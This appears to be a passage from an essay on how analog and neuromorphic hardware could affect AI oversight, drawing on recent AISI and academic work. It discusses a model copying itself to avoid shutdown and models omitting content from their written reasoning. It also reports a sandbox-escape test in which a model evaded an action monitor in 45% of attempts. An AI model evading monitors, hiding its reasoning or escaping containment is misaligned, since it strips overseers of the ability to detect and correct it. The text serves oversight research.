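In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) see advantages for safety as well as problems. Their main worry about oversight is that noise makes an analog system's runs hard to repeat, so an investigator can't easily trace which internal state led to a decision. They add that continuous signals make exact states difficult to identify. This seems a lesser problem, because a converter can turn a continuous signal into a number precise enough for a probe if the noise is small.

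They apply this to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires risk management, which for an analog system would mean more frequent checks and recalibration. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, so operators would need clear tolerances and a procedure for when a device exceeds them. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a developer would have to show that the system stays stable as it ages and its environment changes.

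Kiener and colleagues argue that analog AI would be easier to contain than digital AI. An advanced system might try to avoid being switched off by copying itself to other machines, but it couldn't if its learned weights worked only in one physical device. Developers would also find it harder to merge several systems into a more capable one. They conclude that analog hardware may be safer where dangerous new capabilities are the main concern, while digital hardware is better for making a system follow specific values reliably.

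The containment argument applies to mortal computation but hardly to existing analog chips, which mostly load their weights from a file. A system that could steal this file could run it on a GPU, probably with better accuracy. A mortal computer's weights would work only on the hardware that learned them, which would make the system easier to contain but also harder to study.

Kiener and colleagues also hope that brain-like analog systems will consist of distinct modules whose roles people could understand without tracing every signal. Brain-like hardware doesn't guarantee modularity, since Bazhenov and colleagues saw no separate pathways in their standard spiking networks. Developers can also train ordinary networks on GPUs to be modular.

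### Estimates of a shift

How much this matters depends on whether advanced AI moves to neuromorphic hardware. In 2023 Rager and Webster knew of no published assessment of how likely such hardware was to become competitive in time to affect artificial general intelligence, and they invited forecasters to produce one. No named author appears to have published a probability since. Kiener and colleagues expect analog AI to become more viable in the "not-too-distant future" but give no date. Kashif and colleagues describe neuromorphic chips as moving into real use, but mention small production runs, high design costs and poor compatibility with conventional tools.

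A single probability of a shift to neuromorphic hardware would be hard to interpret. A data center full of NorthPole cards would count as a shift under Kashif and colleagues' definition, but the transformers running on them would still have fixed digital weights. A much smaller number of robots that learn on the chip could create more work for overseers. Separate estimates for analog hardware, spiking models and learning during use would be more useful.

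### Oversight without access to internals

Overseers can learn a lot about a system without reading its activations. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary of work by the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and distinguishes four sources of evidence: internal activations, the reasoning a model writes down, its actions, and its communication with other AI systems. Only reading activations requires access to the chip's internal state. If a language model on neuromorphic hardware wrote its reasoning in English and used ordinary software tools, it would leave the same kind of text and logs as a model on GPUs, and another AI model could check them in the same way.

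Behavioral tests also work on neuromorphic hardware, but variation between chips means more tests are needed. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without misbehaving, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in at most about $3/n$ of such cases. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. Spreading those tests evenly over 100 analog chips gives a similar limit for the group's average, but each chip has then passed only 30 tests, which shows only that its own rate is at most about 10%, so one bad chip could easily go unnoticed. On a chip that learns, the result applies only to the weights it had during the tests.

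Incident reports don't require access to activations either, and they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they are written only after something has gone wrong. If the system has learned since the incident, investigators also need a saved copy of its earlier weights to find the cause.

Written reasoning can give earlier warning, because a model may write down a plan before acting on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring this reasoning as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to detect an intent to misbehave.

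Recent tests suggest that monitorability is fragile. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the tests. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

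Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

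These models run on conventional hardware, so external oversight is weakening even without a shift to neuromorphic chips. A shift could weaken it further. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether models that reason entirely in a hidden internal state will replace those that reason in text. Spiking and recurrent models already carry such a state from token to token, and NeuronSpark takes 12 internal steps per token. If extra steps needed few resources on a neuromorphic chip, developers would have a reason to let a model compute for longer before it writes anything. Its written reasoning could then become less informative, and its activations may also be harder to read on that hardware.
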